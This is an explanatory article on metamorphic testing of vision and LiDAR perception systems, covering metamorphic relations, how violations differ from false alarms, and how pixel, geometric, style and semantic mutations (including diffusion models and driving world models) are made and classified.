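# Metamorphic testing of perception systems: how pixel, geometric, style and semantic mutations differ in the faults they find

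## Testing a vision system without labelled answers

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the right output in advance. The tester runs the program on an input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two results. If the program labels a photograph "dog" and a slightly brighter copy "cat", at least one answer is probably wrong, and the tester can see this without having labelled the photograph. The method dates from the 1990s and suits many kinds of program, including perception systems, which use camera images or laser scans to work out what is in view, where it is and, in a car, which way to steer.

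Software testing usually requires a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. For a payroll program, a pocket calculator is enough. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a procedure. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two cases: either no mechanism exists for computing the expected output, or one exists but takes too many resources to use. Both cases arise in vision. No formula maps pixels to "pedestrian", so a person has to look at the image and write down the answer, known as a label.

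Labelling images by hand is slow and expensive, particularly for pose estimation, the task of locating elbows, wrists and other landmarks on a body. Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* that each system defines its own list of landmarks, so labels drawn for one system can rarely be reused for another. For underwater robots, *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports that images are scarce and that labelling them is limited and costly. Driving has a further difficulty that more money would not fix. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepTest* that a car can safely take a range of steering angles on the same stretch of road. A frame from a dashboard camera therefore has no single correct steering angle to use as a label.

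Crashes and error messages don't help much either. A square-root function should raise an error for a negative number. By contrast, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of some animal for a picture of a car, without raising an error.

### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the correct output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the ends, run the program again and compare the two distances. In their worked case, a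 program with one wrong line returns a distance of 34. Rerunning it with the ends swapped, and on two parts of the route, exposes the mistake.

Suppose a program computes sines to 100 significant figures. Few people could say what the hundredth figure of sin(1.234) should be, but sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the program should return the same number for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the tester knows the program is wrong without knowing the correct value.

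That rule is a metamorphic relation: a transformation of the input paired with an expected relation between the outputs. Write f for the program, x for the original or source input, t for the transformation and e for the effect it should have. The transformed input t(x) is the follow-up input, and the relation reads:

f(t(x)) = e(f(x))

For sin(π − x) = sin(x), t replaces x with π − x and e leaves the output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also use sin(−x) = −sin(x), where t flips the sign of the angle and e flips the sign of the result. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation more generally, as any condition on two or more inputs and their outputs that a correct program must satisfy, so it need not be an equation.

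Satisfying it does not make a program correct. A broken sine program that returns 0 for every angle passes both of the relations above.

### Outputs that should stay the same, and outputs that should change

A same-output relation changes an image in a way that should not affect the system's output. For example, a photo of a dog still shows a dog when it is brightened. In one relation from *MarMot*, by Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), the follow-up image is a slightly brightened copy of the source image, and the follow-up output should be approximately equal to the source output. Duran and colleagues expect the same stability when they turn a picture grey, blur it or lower its resolution, since a person's elbow stays in the same place.

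In a changed-output relation, the output should change by a known amount. Mirroring a road image left to right, for example, should reverse the sign of the steering angle. If a network steers 5° left on the source image, it should steer about 5° right on the mirrored one; if it steers only 2° right, the two outputs disagree by 3°. A similar relation applies to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. According to *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020), an ideal detector's predictions would shift with the image and otherwise stay the same, so moving the image 20 pixels to the right should move every box 20 pixels to the right.

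Changed-output relations take more thought to write, but they catch faults that same-output relations cannot. A steering network that outputs 3° left for every image passes every brightness and blur test because those tests only require the output to stay the same. It fails the mirror test on the first image because the mirrored image should produce 3° right.

Ayerdi and colleagues note that the mirror relation assumes a forward-facing camera in the middle of the vehicle, and that it holds for keeping in lane but not for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on one side only. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the scene. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024), which tests models that predict where people will walk, gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a street, which becomes unreadable. Its tests avoid this by mirroring a simplified map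 of the scene that has no lettering. Reversed signs may also matter in training. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), a model trained on mirrored images predicted steering angles that swung between −60° and +80° on roads with left-hand traffic. The paper attributes the sudden reversals to mirrored signs and reversed lane structures.

"Approximately equal" also needs a number. If the tester demands identical steering angles, harmless wobbles count as failures; if the tester allows a wide margin, real errors slip through. Tian and colleagues set the margin by how accurate the network was in the first place:

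(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θₜ is the angle the network gives for the transformed image, θ̂ is the angle a human driver chose for the source image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the unmodified images. The tester picks λ, and a larger λ allows θₜ to differ more from θ̂. This version of the check still needs a label, θ̂, for each source image, but not for the new images made from it.

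### The systems under test

The discussion below covers five kinds of perception system. They produce different outputs, so the expected effect of the same transformation differs between them.

| System | Output | Expected effect of mirroring the input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One label for the whole image | Same label |
| Object detector | A list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score | Same labels, boxes mirrored |
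| Segmentation network | A label for every pixel | The whole map of labels mirrored |
| Steering network | An angle | Angle changes sign |
| LiDAR perception | Typically three-dimensional boxes around objects | Boxes mirrored along with the scan |

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser light and produce a cloud of points in space instead of a picture. Self-driving cars often carry both LiDAR and cameras.

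A classifier is the easiest to check because its labels either match or differ. Detectors take more work because two boxes almost never coincide exactly. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes the standard measure, intersection over union, which divides the area two boxes share by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover and score 0.67. The tester then has to decide whether 0.67 is high enough to count them as the same box.

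Object detectors can also be tested with relations that don't apply to a classifier that outputs a single label. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into a scene, removes that object's box from the new output and requires the remaining boxes to match those in the original output. For example, if a car is added in one corner, the detector should still find a pedestrian on the far side of the road.

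Real products chain several networks together. *SETA* (2026) tests a railway vision system in which one detector passes what it finds to five classifiers. Under one of its relations, a transformed image may trigger only classifiers that the source image also triggered. It may trigger fewer, which seems sensible for tests that imitate bad weather, because fog can hide a signal but should not make one appear.

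### Violations, faults and false alarms

In an invented example, a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 photographs of animals, then zooms in on the centre of each photograph and runs the classifier again. The zoom is the mutation, meaning the deliberate change to the input, and the relation is the expectation that the label should stay the same. Zooming is a geometric mutation; the other broad families alter pixel values, the style of the whole image or the content of the scene. The two labels agree on 940 photographs and differ on 60.

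Those 60 pairs are violations. A violation is only a pair of outputs that breaks the relation, and someone still has to find out why. The tester looks through all 60 and sorts them:

- In 45, the animal is still in plain view and the classifier has changed its answer anyway.
- In 10, the zoom has left nothing but grass.
- In 5, the zoom has pushed a dog out of the frame and left the cat that was sitting beside it.

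The 45 violations point to a fault in the system, meaning a coding error or a weakness that the network learned in training. A single fault may account for most of them. For example, the classifier may rely on the background to recognise sheep. Duran and colleagues stress that a violation means the output is incorrect on the source image, the follow-up image or both, so a violation alone doesn't show which output is wrong.

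The other 15 are false alarms, because the mutation broke the test and the system may have done nothing wrong. The grass pictures are not valid inputs. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently give it a label from the system's domain, and no animal label fits a patch of grass. They add that a valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look absurd and still be recognisable. The cat pictures are valid but fail on label preservation, which requires that the right answer for the follow-up input still be the one specified by the relation. The right answer is now "cat", but the test counts it as an error.

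A single question to a person can check both whether a generated image is valid and whether it preserves its label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) showed people each generated image and asked them to pick its class or mark it as belonging to none. An answer of "none" means the input is invalid, and a class other than the expected one means the label was not preserved. It is harder to ask such a question about steering. Tian and colleagues concede that the right steering angle after a 30° rotation depends on what the rotated picture contains, so not every violation under rotation is a bug.

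A relation can also fail on an unusual input that its author overlooked. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested an addition routine with the rule that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase the sum. The rule held 99% of the time but failed when both numbers were 0, even though the routine was correct.

In the invented example, a quarter of the violations are false alarms, but the real share may be higher. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that three of its authors checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine. Bad input transformations were the most common cause of the rest. That study tested text, not images, so the figure doesn't carry over to vision, but testers still need to check violations in vision systems before counting them.

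The 940 agreements may also be misleading. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog in both the original and the zoomed photograph, the relation still holds. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) states that its relations require the same class for both images, even if that class is wrong. Barr and colleagues accordingly classify metamorphic testing as a partial oracle, which can answer only some of a tester's questions.

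### Mutation testing and adversarial perturbations

In mutation testing, which is easily confused with metamorphic testing, the tester alters the program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and reruns the tests to see whether they detect the change. This measures the quality of the tests. A study can use both techniques. Ayerdi and colleagues mutate the input by darkening and mirroring images, and they also plant faults in their networks, in one case by giving 15% of the training images a random steering angle.

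Metamorphic testing and adversarial attacks both change the input in ways that should leave the correct answer the same, but they choose the changes differently. A metamorphic tester might darken an image to imitate evening light. An attacker adjusts the pixels until a particular network changes its answer, usually keeping the alteration too faint for people to notice. Riccio and Tonella argue that adversarial corruptions rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions, so testing with them reveals more about security than about everyday function. The two approaches overlap when a tool searches for the amount of blur or brightness that most degrades the system's output, because it uses the attacker's method but makes only changes that weather and cameras can produce.

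## Four families of mutation and how each is made

A tester can mutate a photograph of a dog on grass in four ways. A pixel mutation changes the numbers stored at each pixel, which makes the picture brighter or grainier. A geometric mutation moves the pixels, which tilts or enlarges the dog. A style mutation gives the whole picture a different look, such as snowfall or the brushwork of Van Gogh. A semantic mutation changes what the picture shows, for example by putting the dog in a library. In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divide mutations of a dog photograph in much the same way, but into five classes.

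The families differ in how much the tester controls. A tester who adds 20 to every pixel knows exactly how the image changed, but one who prompts a generative model to "make it snow" has to check the result, because the model may also have removed a pedestrian.

### Pixel mutations

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image is three such grids. Call the grid x. Adding a constant to every number, x + c, changes the brightness. Multiplying every number by a constant, x · c, changes the contrast, because it stretches the gaps between light and dark pixels. Four pixels are enough to show the difference:

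| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 100 | 180 | 230 |
| x + 50 | 90 | 150 | 230 | 255 (280 before clipping) |
| x · 1.5 | 60 | 150 | 255 (270 before clipping) | 255 (345 before clipping) |

Addition leaves the gap between the first two pixels at 60, while multiplication widens it to 90. Pixel values can't exceed 255, so the program clips larger results, and after the multiplication pixels 3 and 4 are both 255. If pixel 4 came from a white lane marking and pixel 3 from pale concrete, the marking is no longer visible, and losing the lane would not be the steering network's fault. Multiplying by more than 1 also brightens the whole picture, so a failure attributed to contrast may really be caused by brightness.

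Blur also uses the neighbouring pixels. The program slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and replaces each pixel with the weighted average of the pixels under the grid. With a 3 × 3 kernel of equal weights, a pixel of 190 surrounded by pixels of 10 becomes (190 + 8 × 10) / 9 = 30. Its eight neighbours also become 30, because the grid covers the bright pixel when centred on any of them, so the dot spreads into a fainter square. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) describes a disc-shaped kernel that imitates an out-of-focus lens, as well as filters that imitate the streaks of a moving object and the radial smear of a zoom.

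Noise adds a different random number to each pixel: x + δ, where δ is a grid the size of the image. Gaussian noise draws those numbers from a normal distribution, and impulse noise scatters isolated bright and dark dots. A common measure of strength, which Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, give in its general form, is the norm of δ:

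‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary length, so changing two pixels by 3 and −4 gives a norm of 5.

Pixel difference is a poor guide to whether an image still makes sense. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) compares two altered copies of a handwritten 1, one missing most of its stroke and the other whole but rotated and rescaled. The copy with the missing stroke differs from the original in fewer pixels, but only the rotated copy still reads as a 1.

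A pixel mutation moves nothing in the image, so the system should return the same label, boxes or steering angle as it did for the source image. This holds only while the scene stays legible, which depends on how severe the mutation is. Tian and colleagues added between 10 and 100 to every pixel for brightness, multiplied by between 1.2 and 3.0 for contrast, and blurred images with averaging kernels from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. The top contrast setting is harsh because clipping turns every pixel above 85 pure white.

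Lambertenghi and colleagues set their scale by eye instead. They strengthened each mutation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just below that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This excludes the worst images. But because each maximum depends on a few people's judgement, level 3 of fog and level 3 of noise may not be equally severe. If fog causes more failures than noise at level 3, the reason may be the mutation itself or how the scales were set.

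### Geometric mutations

Geometric mutations keep the pixel values and change where they lie. Rotation, scaling, translation and shear are all affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. One formula covers them:

[i′, j′]ᵀ = A · [i, j]ᵀ + b

Here (i, j) is a pixel's position measured from the centre of the image, (i′, j′) is its new position, A is a 2 × 2 matrix and b is a shift. In the table below, a semicolon separates the two rows of A. The last column gives the ranges that Tian and colleagues used on dashboard camera images.

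| Mutation | A | b | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ] | [0, 0] | 3° to 30° |
| Scaling | [sₓ, 0; 0, s_y] | [0, 0] | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Translation | [1, 0; 0, 1] | [tₓ, t_y] | 10 to 100 pixels along each axis |
| Horizontal shear | [1, s; 0, 1] | [0, 0] | −0.1 to −1.0 |

For translation, A is the identity matrix, so only b moves the pixels. Wang and colleagues mistakenly print A as a zero matrix, which would send every pixel to the same point.

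Suppose a pixel lies 40 to the right of the centre and 30 above it, and the tester rotates the image by 30° to the left. With cos 30° ≈ 0.866 and sin 30° = 0.5:

i′ = 40 × 0.866 − 30 × 0.5 ≈ 19.6

j′ = 40 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.866 ≈ 46.0

The pixel is still 50 from the centre, as it should be after a rotation. But pixels sit only at whole-number coordinates, so there is none at 19.6, and the program has to blend the values of nearby pixels. Most rotations therefore soften the image slightly, though a quarter turn doesn't need this blending, which is called interpolation.

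Parts of the picture also leave the frame. In an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the top right corner lies 320 pixels to the right of the centre and 240 above it. The same rotation moves that corner to about 368 pixels above the centre, about 128 beyond the top edge. It also leaves empty wedges along the edges, which are usually filled with black and which no camera produces. Enlargement cuts away even more. If the frame keeps its size, a sixfold enlargement leaves one thirty-sixth of the original picture in view.

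The expected output depends on the system. A classifier should usually keep its label, though a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A detector's boxes should move with the pixels, which is simple for a shift but awkward for a rotation, because most detectors draw only upright boxes. For example, if a ball fits exactly in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, rotating the box's corners by 45° and drawing the smallest upright box around them gives a box of about 141 by 141, twice the area. The ball is round, so its correct box is still 100 by 100. A perfect detection therefore scores an intersection over union of only 0.5 against the calculated box, and a test with a strict threshold would report a false violation.

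For steering networks, Tian and colleagues expect roughly the same angle after an affine transformation with small parameters. To decide which are small enough, they filter by the network's average error. They keep a transformation t with parameter p only if

|MSE(t, p) − MSE| ≤ ε

where MSE is the same average error as in their steering margin, MSE(t, p) is its value on the transformed images, and ε is a limit that the tester picks. The filter removes large rotations, for which the right angle has probably changed. It has a cost, though. A network that steers badly in every slightly tilted image because of a real fault also has a high average error, so the filter can discard the evidence of the most widespread faults and keep that of the occasional ones.

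Lambertenghi and colleagues were stricter and dropped rotation, shear and reflection from their driving tests, arguing that even a person might be unable to steer from the resulting images. By reflection they mean attaching a flipped copy of the picture at a certain height, like a lake mirroring a hillside, rather than the left-right mirroring that reverses a steering angle. For segmentation they left out all affine transformations, because the correct label map would have to be transformed with the image, which they considered infeasible for an accurate evaluation. A metamorphic relation could apply the same A and b to the network's own output map, though this would introduce some errors along the edges of objects.

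Affine transformations only roughly approximate a moving camera. When a real camera shifts sideways, a nearby lamp post moves much further across the image than a distant church, whereas translating the image moves both by the same number of pixels.

### Style mutations

A style mutation relies on splitting an image into its content, which is what it shows, and its style, which is how it looks. A common method of artistic style transfer measures both with the inner layers of an already trained vision network, whose units respond to patterns such as edges, curves and patches of texture. The content is a record of which units respond at which positions. The style is a record of which units tend to respond together, regardless of position. The program then looks for an image that minimises

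α · (content distance from the photograph) + β · (style distance from the painting)

Raising β relative to α makes the result more like the painting and less like the photograph, so the ratio β/α controls the severity of the mutation. Faster versions use a separate network trained to produce the restyled image in one pass.

The expected output is the same as the source output, since a dog in the style of Van Gogh is still a dog. However, its breed may no longer be recognisable, because fur texture may be part of what distinguishes one breed from another. One of the image sets that Wang and colleagues mutate covers 120 dog breeds. For driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues rejected artistic styles altogether because they exaggerate textures and shift colours unrealistically.

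Weather transfer is hard to learn from matched photographs because hardly anyone has pictures of the same street, with the same cars in the same places, in both sun and snow. Cycle-consistent networks instead learn from two unmatched collections, one of clear scenes and one of snowy scenes. Two generators train together, with G turning clear scenes into snowy ones and F turning snowy scenes into clear ones. For each direction, a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

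That alone would not be enough, because G could fool its discriminator by producing the same convincing snowy street for every input. Training therefore translates each image there and back, and penalises the difference:

L = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖

Here x is a clear image and y is a snowy one. If a red car vanishes from the snowy version of x, F has little to rebuild it from, and the car's absence from the rebuilt image raises the penalty.

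The penalty encourages the network to preserve content but cannot guarantee it. Wang and colleagues point out that cycle consistency can fail when the images contain dissimilar objects. The penalty can also be zero even though the content has changed. Suppose G adds snow and swaps left and right, while F removes the snow and swaps them back. The round trip restores the original image exactly, so the penalty is zero, and a mirrored snowy road looks as real as any other. But the road now bends the other way, so a test that expects the same steering angle would report a fault when the steering network is correct.

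A basic cycle-consistent network has no severity setting, so it produces the amount of snow typical of its training images. It also needs a new collection of images for each new condition. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this drawback in DeepRoad, an early tool for testing driving networks in different weather. The network works only on images like those it learned from, so one trained on dashcam footage from one city may fail on footage from another.

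### Semantic mutations: latent edits and inserted objects

No formula on pixel values makes a standing dog lie down. A generative model can do it, because it turns a short list of numbers into an image, and nearby lists usually give similar images. The set of all such lists is the model's latent space. If G is the model and z is the list that produces the source image, a latent edit moves z a certain distance in a certain direction and generates the image again:

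x′ = G(z + ‖δ‖ · ŝ)

The direction of the unit vector ŝ determines what changes, and the distance ‖δ‖ determines the severity. For example, DeepWalk, which Yuan and colleagues built in 2021, places photographs of border collies in a 120-dimensional space. In the first dimension, most dogs with negative values face left. In the second, most dogs with negative values stand and most with positive values lie down. Moving a standing, left-facing dog at (−0.4, −0.5) by 0.8 along the second dimension leads to (−0.4, 0.3), which should be a dog lying down and still facing left. The expected label remains "border collie".

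In an ordinary generative model, such a step often changes several things at once. When Yuan and colleagues moved along the axes of BigGAN, an image generator, the posture and orientation of the generated dogs changed together, and small steps sometimes caused abrupt jumps. GCert, their framework for checking mathematically whether a network's answer stays the same over a range of mutations, therefore needs a generative model with two properties. Independence means that a step changes only one thing, so closing the eyes in a portrait does not alter the person's sex. Continuity means that the change grows smoothly with the size of the step, so the halfway point between an upright image and a copy rotated by 30° is a milder rotation.

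To find independent directions, GCert measures how much each part of the image responds to a tiny change in each latent number. These measurements form the Jacobian matrix J. GCert separates JᵀJ into a part that reflects real changes and a part that is mostly noise, then splits the first part into perpendicular directions, each of which becomes one mutation. For continuity, it retrains the generator slightly so that the path between two images becomes as short as possible, which removes sudden detours. Perpendicular directions do not overlap mathematically, but whether each matches a single property that a person would name still depends on the training images, and a generator trained only on portraits with closed eyes cannot produce open ones.

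Longer steps give more varied tests but also more broken images. Yuan and colleagues argue in the DeepWalk paper that this trade-off is especially bad for tools that put all kinds of images into one latent space. Cats and cars occupy separate regions of that space, and the points between them correspond to nothing real. In their analysis, such tools work only for toy datasets such as handwritten digits, so DeepWalk builds a separate map for each class. To make latent edits to a real photograph, the tester must first find a z that reproduces it, and G(z) may not match it exactly. Using G(z) as the source input is safer, because otherwise the test counts the reproduction error as part of the mutation.

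Object insertion needs no generative model. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Cut an object, such as a car, out of another photograph along its outline.
2. Find the objects already in the scene, normally with a detector.
3. Choose a free place and a size that suits it. A car twice as far away should look half as tall.
4. Paste the object in and blend its edges.

As before, the boxes around the original objects should not change. Severity here means how large the new objects are, how many the tester adds and how close they are to the original ones. Step 2 is the weak point, because if the detector draws the box around a pedestrian too small, the program may paste the car over the pedestrian's legs. The pedestrian's box then rightly changes, since the legs are hidden, but the test still reports a violation. Cars that float above the road, or cast no shadow on a sunny day, also make an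 image invalid.

### Semantic mutations with diffusion models

Most newer tools use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to training images. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with a text description guiding each step.

InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model that follows editing instructions such as "put on a pair of glasses for the dog". It is trained on synthetic examples. To make each one, a GPT language model rewrites an image caption and writes a short instruction describing the change, and an image generator produces one picture for the old caption and one for the new. The model learns to turn the first picture into the second when given the instruction. Wang and colleagues also describe another method, in which a language model that can process images receives the photograph and the instruction and describes the edited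 picture. For a lizard in snow, the description adds that snow would cover the branch. A diffusion model then generates the edited picture from the description and the photograph.

Inserting a car into a scene only requires free space, but replacing part of a scene requires more care. To dress a dog, for example, a tool must find the body, replace the visible parts of it and leave the head alone. Wang and colleagues judge the results by three standards, which are also useful for other mutations. A mutation is aligned if it follows the instruction, faithful if it changes nothing else, and valid if the whole image is coherent. If a mutation is not aligned, as when a "rotated" image has not rotated, the system passes without being tested. If it is not faithful, as when closing a person's eyes also changes the nose, a face recognition system may fail a test it should have passed.

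Mutating a driving image should leave the road intact, and Baresi and colleagues compare three ways to do this. With instruction editing, the tester sets a text guidance scale, which controls how strongly the instruction acts, and an image guidance scale, which controls how much of the original structure survives. The road becomes distorted if the text scale is too high, and the image hardly changes if the image scale is too high.

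In inpainting, a mask marks the pixels that belong to the road, and the diffusion model repaints only the rest. The road's shape, markings and position stay the same while a desert or a coastal town appears around it, so the steering angle should not change. In these experiments a driving simulator supplied the mask, so it was perfect. A recorded photograph would need a mask from a segmentation network, and any mistakes in that mask would carry over into the test. Leaving the road unchanged can also make the image look odd, as when a snowy landscape surrounds a dry road.

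A refinement step can blend the original road with its inpainted surroundings. The program adds noise to the whole image, including the road, and then removes it, using a map of the original edges to keep shapes in place. Adding more noise makes the image more coherent, but the road becomes less likely to match the original.

When these edits go wrong, they widen roads or add junctions. Baresi and colleagues therefore run a segmentation network on the source and follow-up images, score how well the two road areas match from 0 to 1, and discard the follow-up if the score is too low. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method. Inpainting did best, as expected, since it leaves the road alone and the check measures only whether the road has survived. An image would still pass if a cyclist at the roadside disappeared, which matters little for lane keeping but a great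 deal for testing a detector.

Generative edits can also be paired with relations that expect the output to change. The position paper *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes using the image generator Stable Diffusion to reverse a lane's direction, which should roughly reverse the planned path. Mirroring the image reverses the lane more precisely. A generated left-hand bend may not be exactly as sharp as the right-hand bend it replaced, so the tester would need a generous tolerance.

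### Weather in three families

Weather can belong to almost any of these families, depending on how the tester makes it. The simplest fog is an overlay that mixes every pixel with pale grey. An equal mix with a grey of 240 turns pixel values of 40 and 100 into 140 and 170, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 30. Tian and colleagues made fog and rain by stacking ready-made Adobe Photoshop filters. Both methods are pixel mutations because they move nothing in the image and involve no model training.

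Uniform fog has a physical flaw, because real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A standard formula takes this into account:

x′ = x · e^(−kd) + w · (1 − e^(−kd))

Here d is the distance to the object, k is the density of the fog and w is its brightness. With k = 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. The tester needs a distance for every pixel, which a single photograph does not directly provide.

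Weather added by a cycle-consistent network is a style mutation. The network has learned what snowy scenes look like, so it can whiten the roofs and dull the sky, but like other learned methods, it may lose or alter content. A diffusion or video model can go further and re-render the scene, with puddles that reflect headlights and snow that covers the lane markings. Hiding the markings changes the content, which makes the mutation at least partly semantic.

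The expected output depends on the mutation. A thin overlay of fog should not change the steering angle. In deep snow, a good driver would slow down and might keep further from the verge, so a test that requires identical behaviour would count good driving as a fault. Baresi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing only how the scene looks, so their snow does not make the road slippery. Two studies can therefore use the same word for quite different tests, and a finding that "snow" exposes many faults is hard to interpret without knowing how the snow was made.

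### Three rival classifications

Published classifications disagree because they use different criteria. Wang and colleagues sort mutations by what they change in the image. Their classes are pixel, geometric, style, perceptual (altering something already there, such as closing a person's eyes) and semantic replacement (putting something new in its place). The four-family scheme merges the last two and adds object insertion, which Wang and colleagues exclude from their study because it depends on a separate detector.

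The GCert paper sorts mutations by mathematical difficulty. Yuan and colleagues call a mutation simple if pixel values change in proportion to its strength, as with brightness and noise. Complex mutations, such as rotation and blur, lack that property but still have a formula. Advanced mutations, such as artistic styles and changes of posture, have no explicit formula. Complex and advanced mutations, including rotation, all count as "semantic-level". This grouping suits the paper's purpose, because a proof about rotations of up to 30° has to cover every angle in that range, and pixel values do not change linearly with the angle.

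Lambertenghi and colleagues found 2,943 papers in a literature search and worked down a ranked list until ten studies in a row added nothing new. They collected 38 mutations from 20 sources and grouped them by visual similarity or technique into eight categories: noise, blur and focus, weather, distortion, affine transformations, graphic patterns, colour and tone, and generative changes. They put brightness and contrast under weather because, they argue, sunrise and sunset alter both.

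| Mutation | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues (GCert) | Lambertenghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Pixel | Simple | Weather |
| Blur | Not placed | Complex, semantic-level | Blur and focus |
| Rotation | Geometric | Complex, semantic-level | Affine |
| Van Gogh style | Style | Advanced, semantic-level | Generative |
| A lying dog stands up | Perceptual | Advanced, semantic-level | Not listed |
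| Glasses on a dog | Semantic replacement | Not listed | Not listed |

Because of these differences, "semantic mutations find more faults" could refer to bionic legs on dogs in one paper and rotated photographs in another. The eight categories mostly subdivide what the four-family scheme calls pixel mutations and don't include inserted cars or replaced backgrounds, so a tester who worked through all eight would not have tried most semantic mutations.

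Some mutations are hard to classify under any scheme. Cutout is a simple pixel operation that places black rectangles on the image, but a rectangle over a pedestrian removes the pedestrian. Elastic distortion is geometric because it moves each pixel by a small random amount, but no choice of A and b describes it.

### Re-rendering recorded drives

Driving companies now make weather and semantic mutations on whole drives recorded by several cameras and sometimes LiDAR. They use world models, which are generative models that produce video of how a scene unfolds. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. Engineers control it with text prompts, driving inputs and a scene layout that sets the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. The announcement presents six times of day, from dawn to night, and five kinds of weather under the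 label "World Mutation". Other examples show an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

The Waymo model generates camera images and LiDAR scans together, so it can keep them consistent. A fog overlay on the camera image alone leaves the LiDAR scan clear, and a car that compares its sensors then receives contradictory data that real fog would not produce. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record. It can continue a recorded drive along a route the car never took, so a mutated drive can become a closed-loop test.

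NVIDIA offers similar tools to other companies. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) describes a model that takes a segmentation map, a depth map and an edge map of the original video and generates a new video that follows them. The user can weight each map differently in different parts of the image, for instance to keep the road close to the original while letting the sky change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Domain Adaptation Gallery*, a set of worked examples that NVIDIA published in November 2025, Wagwani, Matveiev and colleagues use a later version, Cosmos Transfer 2.5. For "heavy rain, wet road with puddles", they set the weights to 0.5 for depth, 0.1 for edges, 0.35 for segmentation and 0 for a fourth control, which preserves the original lighting and background. For one snowstorm, the weights were 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, in the same order. These weights serve as severity settings, but they vary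 from scene to scene, and none of them corresponds to a physical quantity such as millimetres of rain per hour.

Washabaugh and Schwarzberg report in *Foretellix Expands Data Automation Toolchain for AI-Powered AV Development* that Foretellix, which sells software for testing driving systems, has connected Cosmos Transfer to its scenario generator to vary weather, lighting and location. Another NVIDIA product, NuRec, performs a geometric mutation that the affine formula cannot express. According to NVIDIA, NuRec reconstructs a recorded scene and renders it from the camera positions of a different vehicle, so near and distant objects can shift by different amounts, as they would for a real camera.

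The British company Wayve develops a series of driving world models called GAIA. In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues list re-simulating existing scenarios among the model's uses. Its successor, GAIA-3, has a "controlled visual diversity" mode meant to check whether a driving system copes with changing conditions. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold, which could mean a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

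The underlying models are changing faster than the checks on their output. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a successor to Genie 3 that lets users change the weather during a simulation, and NVIDIA introduced its Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation in November 2026. Waymo's announcement does not report how often re-rendering a drive removes a cyclist or adds a lane, and a metamorphic tester needs that number to tell faults from false alarms. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

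## What a violation proves, and why the families should find different faults

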